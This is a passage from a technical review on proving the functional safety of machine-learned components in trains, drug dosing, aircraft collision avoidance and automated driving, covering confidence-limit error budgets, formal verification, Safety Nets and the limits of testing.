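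That assignment leaves the higher SILs dependent on the route that has produced the least so far. In a later paper, *Methods for Ensuring and Proving Functional Safety of Automatic Train Operation Systems*, Shubinsky, Rozenberg and Schäbe (2024) call analytical methods the main tool for preparing a safety case but question whether they suit automatic trains that rely on machine vision. The architecture of such systems is so distributed that engineers find it difficult, and sometimes impossible, to state the safety problem formally. Shubinsky and his co-authors propose drawing the system as a graph of states, attaching a mathematical model to each part of the graph, and having experts estimate the numbers that nobody has measured. This can show how a fault in one part of the train's equipment affects the safety of the whole, but it gives no independent reason to believe the number that an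 expert supplies for the network.

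## What does the argument look like for a simple classifier?

Braband and Schäbe (2020) work through the argument for a classifier that sorts objects into two classes, "left" and "right", from a single measurement X. They assume that X is normally distributed within each class, with mean m_L and standard deviation σ_L for left objects, and m_R and σ_R for right objects. They call the example academic because it treats the true model as known, and they warn that in a real application the developer would have to justify assuming a normal distribution.

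### Two kinds of error

The classifier compares X with a threshold z. It answers "left" if X is at most z and "right" if X is greater. With the brackets that the printed formulas lack, the two error probabilities are

α = 1 − Φ((z − m_L)/σ_L), for a left object called right,

β = Φ((z − m_R)/σ_R), for a right object called left,

where Φ(u) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and spread 1 is at most u.

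Suppose that classifying a left object as right is dangerous. In the tank example, the left objects would be the sets of readings that require closing the inlet, and α would be the probability that the controller leaves it open. Each left object is then a demand on the safety function, so α is a probability of failure on demand. The opposite error, which has probability β, only interrupts production. Raising z lowers α and raises β.

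If the developer knew that m_L = 0 and σ_L = 1, and could allow α = 0.025, the threshold would be 1.96. If right objects had a mean of 4 and a spread of 1, β would be about 0.02, or about one needless closure for every 50 right objects.

### Learning the mean and the spread

The developer does not know these numbers and has to estimate them from labelled examples, which is all the learning that this classifier does. From n left objects, the estimates are

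m̂_L = ΣXᵢ / n and s_L² = Σ(Xᵢ − m̂_L)² / (n − 1).

Using the estimates as if they were the true values would be risky. If the sample happened to be unusually narrow, s_L would be too small, the threshold would be too low, and every copy of the classifier would make too many dangerous errors. Braband and Schäbe therefore replace each estimate by a confidence limit on its unfavourable side. For α, the unfavourable side is a high mean and a large spread:

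upper limit for m_L = m̂_L + t · s_L / √n,

upper limit for σ_L = s_L · √((n − 1) / c).

Here t is the value that a variable with Student's t distribution, with n − 1 degrees of freedom, exceeds with probability γ. This distribution is a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution, and it is used because the spread is itself an estimate. The number c is the value that a chi-squared variable, also with n − 1 degrees of freedom, falls below with probability γ. If the measurements are normally distributed, each limit fails to cover the true value in a fraction γ of all samples.

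Take 100 left objects with sample mean 0 and sample spread 1, and let γ be 0.0125. Then t is 2.28 and c is 70.2, so the limits are 0.23 for the mean and 1.19 for the spread. To keep α at 0.025 even in this unfavourable case, the developer needs

z = 0.23 + 1.96 × 1.19 ≈ 2.56

instead of 1.96. If the true mean and spread are 0 and 1 after all, the dangerous error is only about 0.005. The price is that β rises from 0.02 to 0.07.

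The printed paper contains several slips that don't affect the method, but anyone who puts numbers into its formulas will get different results. Brackets are missing, so the spread divides only the mean and drops out when the mean is 0. The text correctly specifies an upper limit on m_L and a lower limit on m_R, but the formulas that follow swap the two signs, which would give a threshold of 2.10, which is too low. The formula for the variance of the left objects divides by the size of the right sample minus one, instead of the size of the left sample minus one. The notation for the chi-squared value suggests the upper quantile, which would shrink the spread to 0.86 when it should be enlarged. Finally, the instruction for calculating the dangerous error refers to the paper's neural network formula and the estimates for right objects, instead of the formula for α and the limits for left objects.

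### Spending the budget

A SIL 1 function may fail on at most one demand in ten. Braband and Schäbe give half of this 0.1 to the hardware and half to the algorithm, and divide the algorithm's half as

0.05 = α + 2γ, with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

*How to Properly Apply Systems of Artificial Intelligence* (Schäbe and Shubinsky, 2024) points out that the hardware then has to be better than in a system without a learned component. A single device with half the allowance has to be tested twice as often or replaced with one that fails half as often.

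γ appears twice because α depends on two limits, one for the mean and one for the spread, and either can be wrong. In *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers*, Günther and Liggesmeyer (2023) show that the probability of a dangerous error is at most α if both limits hold. If either fails, they assume the worst case, that the object is misclassified. At least one limit fails with probability at most 2γ, so the total probability of a dangerous error is at most α + 2γ.

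This sum mixes two kinds of probability. The 0.025 for α means that at most 25 of every thousand left objects are misclassified. The 0.0125 for γ is the proportion of limits that would be wrong if the developer repeatedly collected a new sample and calculated a new limit from it. But the developer has only one sample, and its limit either covers the true value or doesn't, so in conventional (frequentist) statistics one can't say that this limit is wrong with probability 0.0125. Braband and Schäbe therefore describe their interpretation of γ as Bayesian, which means that a probability can express how strongly one should believe something about a fixed but unknown quantity. This requires a prior, a distribution that describes beliefs before the data come in. They ask for "an appropriate prior" without naming one. The usual choice treats all values of the mean, and of the logarithm of the spread,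 as equally plausible, and it gives exactly the limits above.

Someone who accepts that prior can also directly calculate the probability that the next left object exceeds the threshold. For the same 100 objects, a threshold of 1.67 is enough to reduce this probability to 0.05. The threshold of 2.56 is therefore very cautious, largely because the sum treats a slightly wrong limit as a total failure of the classifier. However, the direct calculation averages over lucky and unlucky samples, whereas the limits give high confidence that α itself is below 0.025. An assessor may well prefer the limits, since one unlucky sample would affect every copy of the product.

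The equal split between α and 2γ is also a choice. With α = 0.043 and γ = 0.0035, the total is still 0.05, but the threshold falls to 2.39. Günther and Liggesmeyer start from a finished classifier and use a computer to search for the values that give the lowest bound on its error.

### The same calculation at SIL 4

Braband and Schäbe leave SIL 4 as an exercise. Splitting its limit of 0.0001 per demand in the same way leaves 0.00005 for the algorithm, with α = 0.000025 and γ = 0.0000125. If the mean and spread were known to be 0 and 1, the threshold would be 4.06. With 100 objects, the limits are 0.44 for the mean and 1.40 for the spread, and the threshold rises to about 6.1.

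With right objects at a mean of 4, this classifier would be useless, because it would classify 98 per cent of them as left. Their mean would have to be about 8.2 to bring β back to 0.02. A developer can meet a SIL 4 budget in this way only if the measurement separates the two classes very widely.

As few as 100 objects can support a SIL 4 claim because X is assumed to be normally distributed. Without that assumption, a tester who allots 0.000025 to the error rate and accepts a 0.000025 chance that the bound is wrong would need about 424,000 left objects in a row without an error. The assumption therefore takes the place of more than 400,000 observations that were never made. The corresponding number at SIL 1 is 146, so the assumption saves little data there.

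### What if the measurement is not normal?

Suppose the left objects' measurements follow Student's distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, scaled to keep the mean at 0 and the spread at 1. This family of curves described the uncertainty of an estimated mean earlier, but here it describes the measurements themselves. The table gives the probability that a left object's measurement exceeds each threshold.

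| Threshold | Where it comes from | Normal | Student, 5 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | SIL 1, mean and spread known | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| 2.56 | SIL 1, 100 objects | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| 4.06 | SIL 4, mean and spread known | 0.000025 | 0.0017 |
| 6.12 | SIL 4, 100 objects | 0.0000000005 | 0.00026 |

At SIL 1 the wrong assumption raises the dangerous error from 0.005 to 0.011, which is still well below the 0.025 set aside for α. At SIL 4 the error of 0.00026 is about five times the component's share of the budget. It exceeds the limit for the whole function even without counting hardware failures, so the function would at best reach SIL 3.

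The confidence limits don't protect against this because they assume the shape of the curve and cover only the uncertainty about its mean and spread. Collecting more data can make the problem worse. With 10,000 objects and the same sample mean and spread, the limits tighten and the SIL 4 threshold falls to 4.22. If the measurement follows the Student distribution, the dangerous error at that threshold is 0.0014, more than five times what it was with 100 objects. The error grows because the wider limits from the smaller sample had provided a safety margin that happened to compensate for the wrong model.

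### Would 100 observations reveal it?

The two distributions are hard to tell apart in the range where most of the data lie. Among 100 left objects, an average of 2.5 would exceed 1.96 if the measurement is normal and 2.6 if it follows the Student distribution. The dangerous region lies much further out. Under the Student distribution, only about one left object in 3,800 exceeds 6.12, so 97 per cent of samples of 100 contain none above that value.

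A developer can do better than counting by using a standard test of normality, which takes into account the shape of the whole sample. *New fat-tail normality test based on conditional second moments* (Jelito and Pitera, 2018) reports simulations of three such tests on samples of 100 from a Student distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. Each test was set to reject a normal sample 5 per cent of the time. The Anderson–Darling test, which measures the distance between the observed and expected distributions, detected the departure from normality in 48 per cent of the samples. The Shapiro–Wilk test, based on a regression coefficient, detected it in 56 per cent, and the Jarque–Bera test, which measures asymmetry and the weight of the tails, in 65 per cent. Jelito and Pitera's own test, which compares the variance in the outer fifths of the sample with that in the middle, detected it in 70 per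 cent when set to test only for heavy tails.

With 100 observations, the standard tests miss this distribution's departure from normal in a third to half of samples. A developer should certainly run such a test, but a SIL 4 claim cannot rest on a check that fails so often. With 250 observations the tests detected the departure in 82 to 92 per cent of samples, and with the 10,000 of the previous example they would hardly ever miss it. Other distributions can be harder to detect. A measurement could be normal in all but one case in 10,000, when a loose contact or a film of dirt produces a wild value. A sample of 100 would almost certainly miss this, and one such value per 10,000 objects is already twice the algorithm's share at SIL 4.

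The missing evidence has to come from knowledge of how the measurement arises. Schäbe and Shubinsky illustrate this with the sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the information a sample holds about the model's parameters. For a normal sample, the mean and standard deviation are sufficient, so the 100 measurements can be reduced to two numbers without loss, but only because assuming a normal model adds information that is not in the data. Schäbe and Shubinsky accept that an AI system might propose such a model, but they want the developer to check it against the process that produced the data.

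The central limit theorem shows that the sum of many small, independent disturbances is approximately normal, which is a good reason to expect a bell curve from, say, electrical noise in a sensor. However, the approximation is best near the centre and can have a large relative error six standard deviations out. For SIL 4, the developer would need a theory of the noise that holds at that distance, and an argument that nothing else disturbs the sensor more often than about once in 20,000 demands, which is the algorithm's entire share of the permitted failure probability.

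### From a measurement to a trained classifier

Many learned components calculate a single score and compare it with a threshold, while few decide from one raw measurement. Günther and Liggesmeyer apply the method to that score, so only the score has to be normally distributed. This holds, for instance, if the inputs are jointly normal and the score is a weighted sum of them, as in a linear support vector machine.

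Günther and Liggesmeyer tried the method on a public set of nine-feature breast cancer records, using half of each class for training and half for testing. The scores of the malignant cases passed a Jarque–Bera test for normality. The classifier wrongly called 4.5 per cent of these cases benign. The fitted normal curve underestimated this rate at 3.0 per cent, but the upper confidence bound of 7.5 per cent covered it. The scores of the benign cases failed the test, so Günther and Liggesmeyer regard the bound for those cases as unreliable, even though it lay above the observed error rate. There were little more than 100 malignant test cases, and at that sample size the Jarque–Bera test fails about one time in three to detect the heavy-tailed distribution described above.

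Günther and Liggesmeyer end by asking how close to normal a score's distribution has to be. The table above suggests that the answer depends on the SIL. At SIL 1, a distribution with clearly heavier tails was close enough, but at SIL 4 the curve has to be right in a region where the developer has no data. Braband and Schäbe use analytical models at the higher SILs because tests are insufficient there, but tests cannot confirm the curve in that region either. A developer without a theory of the score's distribution could use distribution-free error bounds, but these need far more data.

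## Which learned components have a scientific theory to be checked against?

How much theory an assessor can check a learned component against depends mainly on what its output represents. If a component proposes drug doses, the assessor can use pharmacology to predict how much a dose will raise the drug's concentration in the blood, and so identify doses that are too large. A pedestrian detector can't be checked this way, because no science predicts which arrangements of pixels are pedestrians. Many learned components fall between these two cases because they copy the results of a slower calculation or control a machine whose motion engineers can describe with equations.

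### A dosing controller and a model of the body

Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much can damage the kidneys, too little leaves the infection untreated, and the range between is narrow. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to choose a dose every 12 hours, then set out to prove that, under a standard model of the body, its doses never push the drug's concentration above a chosen limit. The network's inputs are the current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units and learned by imitating a rule-based dosing program on 50 simulated patients.

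The one-compartment model treats the body as a single well-mixed volume V. A dose D passes into the blood at a rate that depends on an absorption constant k_a. The body removes the drug at a rate proportional to its concentration, with an elimination constant k_e. At time t after the dose, the concentration is

C(D, t) = D·k_a / (V·(k_a − k_e)) · (e^(−k_e·t) − e^(−k_a·t)).

The concentration rises to a peak at t* = ln(k_a/k_e) / (k_a − k_e) and then falls. Suppose k_a is 1 per hour, k_e is 0.1 per hour and V is 50 litres. The peak then comes 2.6 hours after the dose, and a 1,000-milligram dose raises the concentration by at most 15.5 milligrams per litre.

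The safety property requires that the total concentration never exceed the limit C_safe, for any starting concentration up to C_safe and any number of doses. Programs that verify neural networks can't check this directly because they handle linear conditions on one evaluation of the network, and the property involves exponentials and an unlimited series of doses. Sirman and colleagues therefore looked for a simpler condition on the network that implies the property.

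Consider the moment when the network chooses a dose, with concentration c already in the blood. If the doses are at least t* apart, every earlier dose has passed its peak and its contribution can only fall. The total can then never exceed c plus the peak of the new dose. This peak is proportional to the dose, so it equals K·f(c), where f(c) is the network's dose and K is the peak that one unit of the drug produces. It is enough that

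c + K·f(c) ≤ C_safe for every c from 0 to C_safe.

With the constants above and a limit of 40 milligrams per litre, a patient whose concentration is already 20 may receive at most about 1,290 milligrams. If the network always meets this condition, a concentration below the limit at one dose stays below it until the next, and the same reasoning applies to each later dose. Sirman and colleagues proved this by induction in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

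Once the patient's constants are fixed, the condition on the network is linear, so a solver called Marabou can check it. Marabou translates the network's arithmetic into constraints and searches for inputs that break the condition. The search covers every temperature from 36.5 to 40 °C, every age from 18 to 89, every weight from 50 to 100 kilograms, and similar ranges for the other two inputs. If it finds nothing, the condition holds throughout those ranges, including at points that no test would have tried. Sirman and colleagues had to change the condition close to the limit, because their tools could verify only strict inequalities and no dose satisfies one at the limit itself. In the top 1 per cent of the concentration range, they instead require a dose smaller than a tiny amount that they count as zero.

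None of this shows that a real patient follows the model. If V were 35 litres instead of 50, the permitted 1,290 milligrams would raise the concentration in the example to about 49, above the limit of 40. Sirman and colleagues adjusted V for age and weight when they simulated patients, but left the adjustment out of the verified condition because it would have made the condition non-linear. They also acknowledge that more accurate models of vancomycin use several compartments.

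An assessor who knew pharmacology would probably object even earlier, because the equation describes a drug that the patient swallows. The gut absorbs very little vancomycin, so doctors treat severe infections by infusing it into a vein. The proof would probably still hold with a different equation, since it needs only a single peak followed by a decline. But Braband and Schäbe's model check should detect this kind of mismatch, which neither Marabou nor Rocq could have detected.

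The formal statement also fails to count any drug already in the blood at the start. That drug influences the first dose, but the statement defines the total concentration as the sum of the doses the controller gives. This looks easy to repair, because a measured concentration would include the earlier drug and the same condition on the network would still be enough. Sirman and colleagues also acknowledge that Rocq accepts the solver's result as an axiom, without a certificate it could check. A bug in the solver or in the translation could therefore invalidate the proof.

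Pharmacology gives a maximum dose here, but not the best dose, so the pharmacological model cannot replace the network, which still has to choose a dose below the maximum. Nobody knows how well the network chooses, because Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate it as a treatment, and a network that gave every patient almost no drug would pass verification. An ordinary program could also enforce the maximum by reducing any larger dose to it, and then nobody would have to verify the network. With either method, the network would need no share of the failure budget for overdoses, which would leave more for errors in the measured concentration and for differences between patients.

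### Networks that copy a table

Some learned components approximate a calculation that engineers can already perform, but that takes too much time or memory in service. These components can be checked against the program that does the original calculation. ACAS X, the planned successor to the system that warns airline pilots of collisions, looks up its advice in precomputed tables. Even a reduced table for unmanned aircraft needs at least 4 gibibytes of memory, while a recent flight management computer has about half a gibibyte.

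In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) worked with two simplified open-source versions, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. Each input, such as the distance or bearing of the other aircraft, takes a limited number of values, so the possible situations form a finite grid. They trained networks on the entire table and compared the networks' advice with the table's at every grid point. They stored the correct advice for each disagreement in an extra table, which the system consults before it runs a network. Damour and colleagues introduced this combination in 2021 under the name Safety Net.

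Christensen and colleagues trained and tested the networks on the same data, because the networks will never receive an input outside it. They aimed to overfit, which is normally a danger. A poor network makes the extra table longer but doesn't make the system's advice wrong.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Points that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
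| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the extra table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Time per answer on an ordinary processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

The answers come far faster than necessary, since ACAS X updates its advice only about once a second. The case for the memory savings is weaker. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with the 4 gibibytes for ACAS X, but HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems. A plain list with one byte of advice per grid point would give identical advice and take about 2 mebibytes for HCAS and 35 for VCAS, less than the Safety Net needs in both cases. The team estimates that more compact storage would shrink the VCAS system to about 20 mebibytes, modestly smaller than the plain list. The networks may be worth having at full scale, which the team puts at about 1.2 billion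 grid points per subsystem for unmanned aircraft, but the team did not build a system of that size.

Real aircraft are almost never exactly at a grid point, so the Safety Net gives the advice for the nearest one. HCAS has 41 bearings around the full circle. If they are evenly spaced, this rounding can shift the other aircraft by up to 4.5 degrees, which is nearly 800 feet sideways at a distance of 10,000 feet. The original tables interpolate between neighbouring points, but a Safety Net of this kind can't because it keeps only the best advice and discards the scores behind it. The guarantee of correct advice therefore applies only at the grid points.

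Damour and colleagues had also covered the space between the points. They divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used verification tools to prove, box by box, that the network could give only advice consistent with the table. Where the proof failed, they stored the table's own entries. This guarantee is stronger, but it applies only to a reduced problem, with fixed speeds and a single value for the time to closest approach.

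A network that passes an exhaustive comparison with its reference table also reproduces every error in the table. The tables depend on assumptions about how aircraft move and how pilots respond, and HCAS assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. An assessor can use mechanics to confirm where two aircraft will be after a turn, but not how often a pilot will ignore the advice. The assessor therefore needs other evidence for the table, as with conventional software. The comparison shows only that the network adds no errors at the grid points.

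The pressurised tank's network could be checked in the same way. With 100 values for each of its three inputs, the grid would have a million points. But if the reference were a detailed simulation that took an hour per point, running it for the whole grid would take a million hours of computing, and each additional input would multiply that time by 100.

### Learned controllers and control theory

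Control engineers can often prove from a machine's equations that it will stay within safe limits. One tool for this is the barrier certificate. Let x be the state of the machine, F(x) the controller's command, and g(x, F(x)) the state that follows. A function B is a barrier certificate if

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state,
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state, and
- B(g(x, F(x))) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0.

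The machine then can't get from a starting state to an unsafe one, since B would have to become positive. The vancomycin proof has essentially this form, with B equal to the concentration minus the limit.

Suppose the tank's network also read the pressure once a second, and the pressure must never exceed 20 bar. Suppose too that the gas laws limit the rise to 0.5 bar per second and the inlet valve takes 4 seconds to close. If the network leaves the valve open at one reading, the pressure can rise by 0.5 bar before the next reading and by another 2 bar while the valve closes. So the network must output "close" at every pressure above 17.5 bar, whatever its other readings are. A solver such as Marabou could check whether it does.

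Sirman and colleagues say the method closest to their own is VerSAILLE, which Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer published in 2024. The engineer first uses the machine's differential equations to prove that a range of commands is safe in each state. A verification tool then checks whether the network always chooses a command from that range. If it does, the safety proof applies to that network too. Teuber and colleagues demonstrated the method on aircraft collision avoidance.

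Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, want to extend this way of thinking to AI in general. They observe that control theory works with explicit equations, while a trained network represents its behaviour only implicitly. Some of its methods do carry over to some learned controllers. Lyapunov analysis, for example, looks for a quantity, similar to energy, that keeps falling as the system settles. Ullrich and colleagues propose definitions of stability and robustness for any system built from data, but leave the versions for particular kinds of system to future work, so an assessor could not yet use their framework to accept or reject a component.

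All these proofs depend on g, and g may change in the situations that matter most. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, describes NASA flights in the early 2000s in which neural networks adjusted the controls of a modified F-15. One purpose was to let the pilot fly normally after the aircraft had lost some of its control surfaces. Such damage changes g, and if the network keeps learning in flight, F changes too. Ladkin objects that the architecture in ISO/IEC TR 5469 does not fit such controllers. The paper also quotes a 2010 account of how engineers verified them. They used Monte Carlo simulation, which tries many random conditions, over what the account calls "an exhaustive state space". Random simulation cannot exhaust a continuous space, so this was large-scale testing rather than proof.

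### Inferring safe behaviour from a hidden state machine

When nobody has equations for a system, engineers can try to infer an explicit description from its behaviour. *Data-Driven Probabilistic Evaluation of Logic Properties with PAC-Confidence on Mealy Machines* (Plambeck, Salamati and colleagues, 2025) does this for systems that behave like a Mealy machine, which has a finite number of states and responds to each input by producing an output and moving to its next state. The paper's example is a car with a lane-keeping system. The car can be in its lane, on the left boundary, on the right boundary or outside the lane, and the driver can steer left, steer right or go straight. If the car leaves the lane, the system steers it back to the centre.

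The method treats the machine as unknown, but someone must be able to run the system on any sequence of n inputs and see whether it ends in a safe state. The method collects L random sequences that end safely. For each one, it tries every alternative input at every step and drops the inputs that don't matter, which leaves a set of rules describing safe sequences. If the rules cover x_S sequences, and all sequences of the three possible inputs are equally likely, the probability of ending safely is x_S / 3ⁿ.

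The guarantee comes from Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. If

L ≥ 2h(x_S + ln h),

then with a confidence of at least 1 − 1/h, the rules include no unsafe sequence and miss a safe one with a probability of at most 1/h. The possible errors are therefore mostly on the cautious side. Plambeck and colleagues used L = 1,000 and, as a comparison, also measured the share of safe endings in 1,000 random sequences.

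| Steps | Possible sequences | Safe sequences found | Estimated probability of safety | Confidence | Share safe in random trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 23 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 81 | 71 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 243 | 207 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 988 | 0.02 | about 0 | 0.87 |

Plambeck and colleagues concede that the method fails at ten steps, and the confidence of zero shows this. With three to five steps, the 1,000 samples outnumber the possible sequences, so trying each sequence once would have taken fewer tests and given certainty. The formula requires more samples than there are sequences for any system unless fewer than one sequence in 2h ends safely. At 95 per cent confidence, that means fewer than one in 40, and nobody would want to certify a system that unsafe.

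The probability also depends on the assumption that all sequences are equally likely, but drivers don't steer at random. Although the inferred rules are easy to read, they only summarize test results, so they add no independent evidence unless an engineer compares them with the mechanics of steering.

### Perception and vague domains

A pedestrian detector has no equation or table to be checked against, and Ladkin's distinction between precise and vague domains helps explain why. He defines a domain as a collection of kinds of objects, with their properties and relations, and a language for making statements about them. A domain is precise to the extent that its statements are definitely true or false in the real world, and otherwise vague. "The concentration is above 40 milligrams per litre" belongs to a precise domain. "This is a pedestrian" is vaguer, since people may disagree about whether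 it applies to someone on a scooter or climbing out of a car.

Ladkin calls a component accurate to the extent that its answers agree with the real ones, and traceable to the extent that it can produce, on request, a chain of reasoning that justifies its answers. A component for a vague domain can still be accurate. Ladkin's example is a network that looks for anomalies in magnetic resonance scans. It has to translate pixels into anatomy and then mark areas of concern. Doctors judge its accuracy by comparing its results with expert opinion and with what later happens to the patients. It could also be traceable if it reported the anatomy it had identified and the features that made an area suspicious. A doctor could check the anatomy fairly precisely, but the judgment that an area is suspicious less precisely.

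To assess safety, Ladkin asks which queries the rest of the system sends to the component, and whether anyone can argue that it answers them accurately. This helps because designers can sometimes replace a vague query with a more precise one. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, recount that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and other or unknown object. With each change the software disregarded her earlier movements, so it never determined where she was going. Her classification was a matter of definition, but whether something solid was moving into the car's path had a definite answer that mechanics could have helped to check.

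The usual measure of accuracy may also reflect the hazard poorly. Developers often score object detectors by intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area they cover. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) shows with a simple example that a better score does not necessarily mean fewer collisions. Suppose one predicted outline leaves out the fifth of a pedestrian nearest the car's path, while another contains the whole pedestrian but is 50% larger than the true outline. The first scores 0.8 and the second 0.67, although the second is safer to steer by.

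### Do large networks admit any theory?

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that large networks have no useful theory, whatever their domain. In his account, tests of an engineering product mainly support a theory of the product, which predicts the untested cases. He imagines a multiplier that looks up its answers in an enormous table of unknown origin and gets 120 test cases right. The only theory of this device is the table itself, so the tests provide no evidence about the other entries. People trust a pocket calculator because it follows a procedure that provably works for any pair of numbers. Worden puts large networks in the same class as the table because a full description would list billions of weights, and the only way to predict an output from that list is to run the network. He concludes that a safety argument has to rest on the whole system, including something outside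 the network that can veto its outputs.

Part of this goes too far. If the 120 test cases are a random sample of the inputs the multiplier will receive in use, the 3/n rule limits its error probability to about 2.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This bound is weak, but it requires no theory of the multiplier. Worden also claims that nobody can prove a general property of such a network across a set of inputs, because a tiny change in the input might change the output completely. But a solver can check a property of the vancomycin network over a continuous range of inputs, even though no one has a theory of that network's roughly 9,000 parameters. The network is small, and the theory that makes the check useful is about the body.

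Worden's main targets are far larger, and size affects what solvers can do. But in perception, even a perfect solver could not verify that a detector finds every pedestrian, because the detector has no formal specification.

### Checking the model of the surroundings

Jha and colleagues share much of Worden's pessimism about networks. They regard image classifiers as elaborate curve fitting. Changing a few pixels can make a classifier fail, and they take this as evidence that each correctly classified image may have many misclassified ones close to it. They therefore propose model-centred assurance, which concentrates on the system's model of its surroundings. For an automated car, this is a map of the nearby lanes, vehicles and pedestrians. If the map is reliable, conventional software can check every planned action against it.

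Jha and colleagues require the map to be only "safely approximate", which means that any action that is safe according to the map is also safe in the world. The converse need not hold, so the map may include a car that could be hidden behind a truck.

To keep the map accurate, Jha and colleagues reverse the usual order of processing. The software uses the current map to predict what the sensors will report next, then compares the prediction with the actual report. A small difference leads to a small correction, but a large one means a sensor or its interpretation has failed, the map is wrong, or something unexpected has happened, and a separate reasoning program has to find out which. Suppose a van has a picture of a bicycle on its rear doors and the classifier suddenly reports a bicycle. The software has used the map to predict a van, and if the road is a motorway where bicycles are illegal,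 the reasoning program can keep classifying the object as a van.

An assessor can compare this kind of prediction with theory, because mechanics limits how far a pedestrian can move in a tenth of a second. But mechanics is no help if the pedestrian is missing from the map. Jha and colleagues give the example of a system that is blind to red cars. Its map contains no red cars, so it predicts none, the sensors report none, and the prediction error stays small until the collision. They would look for such faults by comparing the map with what the simulation contained over a few million miles of simulated driving. This is still testing, although a fault that affects every red car is much easier to find than one that needs a rare coincidence. It also relies on simulated images triggering the same faults as real ones.

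Jha and colleagues call their paper purely conceptual and give no mathematics or case study. The hardest step in their argument, that small prediction errors guarantee a safely approximate map, is therefore still unproven.

### Interpretability as safety evidence

Researchers could also try to answer Worden by working out what a network has learned. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), the report of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, contains an early call to use explanations of neural networks as evidence in safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists interpretability analysis as one type of evidence, in the same category as formal proofs. However, it is a template for safety cases, and listing a type of evidence there does not show how much that evidence can prove.

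*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives a worked example of a safety monitor that learns human-readable rules for when a car's perception becomes unreliable. The rules are in fuzzy logic, which lets a condition such as "dark" be true to a degree. They are used to write a readable specification of the conditions in which the car may drive, and the safety case leaves out data from the excluded conditions. The reported misperception rate in the remaining conditions is still about 0.23, and a human expert has to review the resulting safety bound. The rules can justify keeping the car off the road in certain conditions, but they don't explain how the perception network recognises anything, so the network remains as opaque as before.

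Explanations of the network itself are more useful for rejecting a component than for accepting it. If an analysis exposes a shortcut, such as the bear classifier's reliance on snow, the developer has a good reason to retrain the network. An analysis showing that the classifier relies on the bear establishes this only for the images analysed, so the developer still needs a reason to believe that it does so for other images.

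## What can black-box testing and failure-free operation show?

If no theory covers a component, the developer has to judge it by its outputs. Black-box testing does this without using any knowledge of the component's internals. Engineers can find and correct faults by choosing inputs that seem likely to cause failures. Drawing inputs at random from the operational profile also lets them put an upper limit on the probability of failure. A record of operation can serve as such a random sample because the environment supplied the inputs.

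### Tests that engineers choose

A conventional pressure trip is required to close the inlet valve at 16 bar. A tester raises the pressure to 18 bar and checks that the valve closes, then tries 15.9, 16.0 and 16.1 bar, because programmers easily confuse "above" with "at or above". These few tests are convincing because the program contains a single comparison. If it gives the right answer just above the limit, it will also do so at 17 or 19 bar. The tank's neural network contains no such comparison, so a correct answer for one combination of readings is only weak evidence about another.

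Developers of automated cars assemble suites of scenarios, such as a child running out from behind a parked van or low sun on a wet road. They choose scenarios for what could go wrong, regardless of how often each occurs. Such a suite is good at finding faults, but passing it doesn't give a failure rate. In Pai's formula, a test gives 1(x), whether the network errs on input x, but not Pr(x), how often x occurs.

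A detector that misses every pedestrian in a wheelchair may still pass a suite of 1,000 scenarios if none of them includes a wheelchair. If one pedestrian in 200 uses a wheelchair, the detector will miss at least 0.5 per cent of pedestrians in service. A random sample of 1,000 pedestrians would have had a more than 99 per cent chance of including a wheelchair user. Testing can just as easily overstate the risk, because a search may find thousands of failures that occur only in conditions that never arise in service.

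Testers of ordinary software measure thoroughness by code coverage, the share of the program's statements that at least one test has executed, because an untested statement may hide a fault. In a neural network, a single input executes every multiplication and addition, so coverage reaches 100 per cent after one test. In 2017, researchers therefore proposed neuron coverage, which counts the units whose output has exceeded a threshold in at least one test. Later versions divide each unit's output range into bands and count the bands that the tests have reached.

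Neuron coverage measures each unit separately, but the network's answer depends on all of them together. A handful of tests may be enough to push every unit in a 100-unit layer above the threshold once, while the layer has about 10³⁰ possible combinations of units above and below it.

### A search for dangerous pulses

*Fuzzing the brain* (Downing, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites four earlier studies as evidence that neuron coverage is a poor indicator of how robust a network is. It compares neuron coverage with alternatives on networks for visual prostheses. These implants turn camera images into electrical pulses to the retina or the visual cortex, so that a blind person perceives spots of light. An encoder network chooses the pulses. In the retinal version, it sets the amplitude, frequency and duration for each of 225 electrodes.

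Too much charge can damage tissue, and Downing and colleagues wrote the safety limits as inequalities. On each retinal electrode, pulse duration times amplitude may not exceed 0.628 microcoulombs. The total current through all the electrodes may not exceed 6 milliamperes. Another inequality rules out pulses that are impossible because they would last longer than the interval before the next one.

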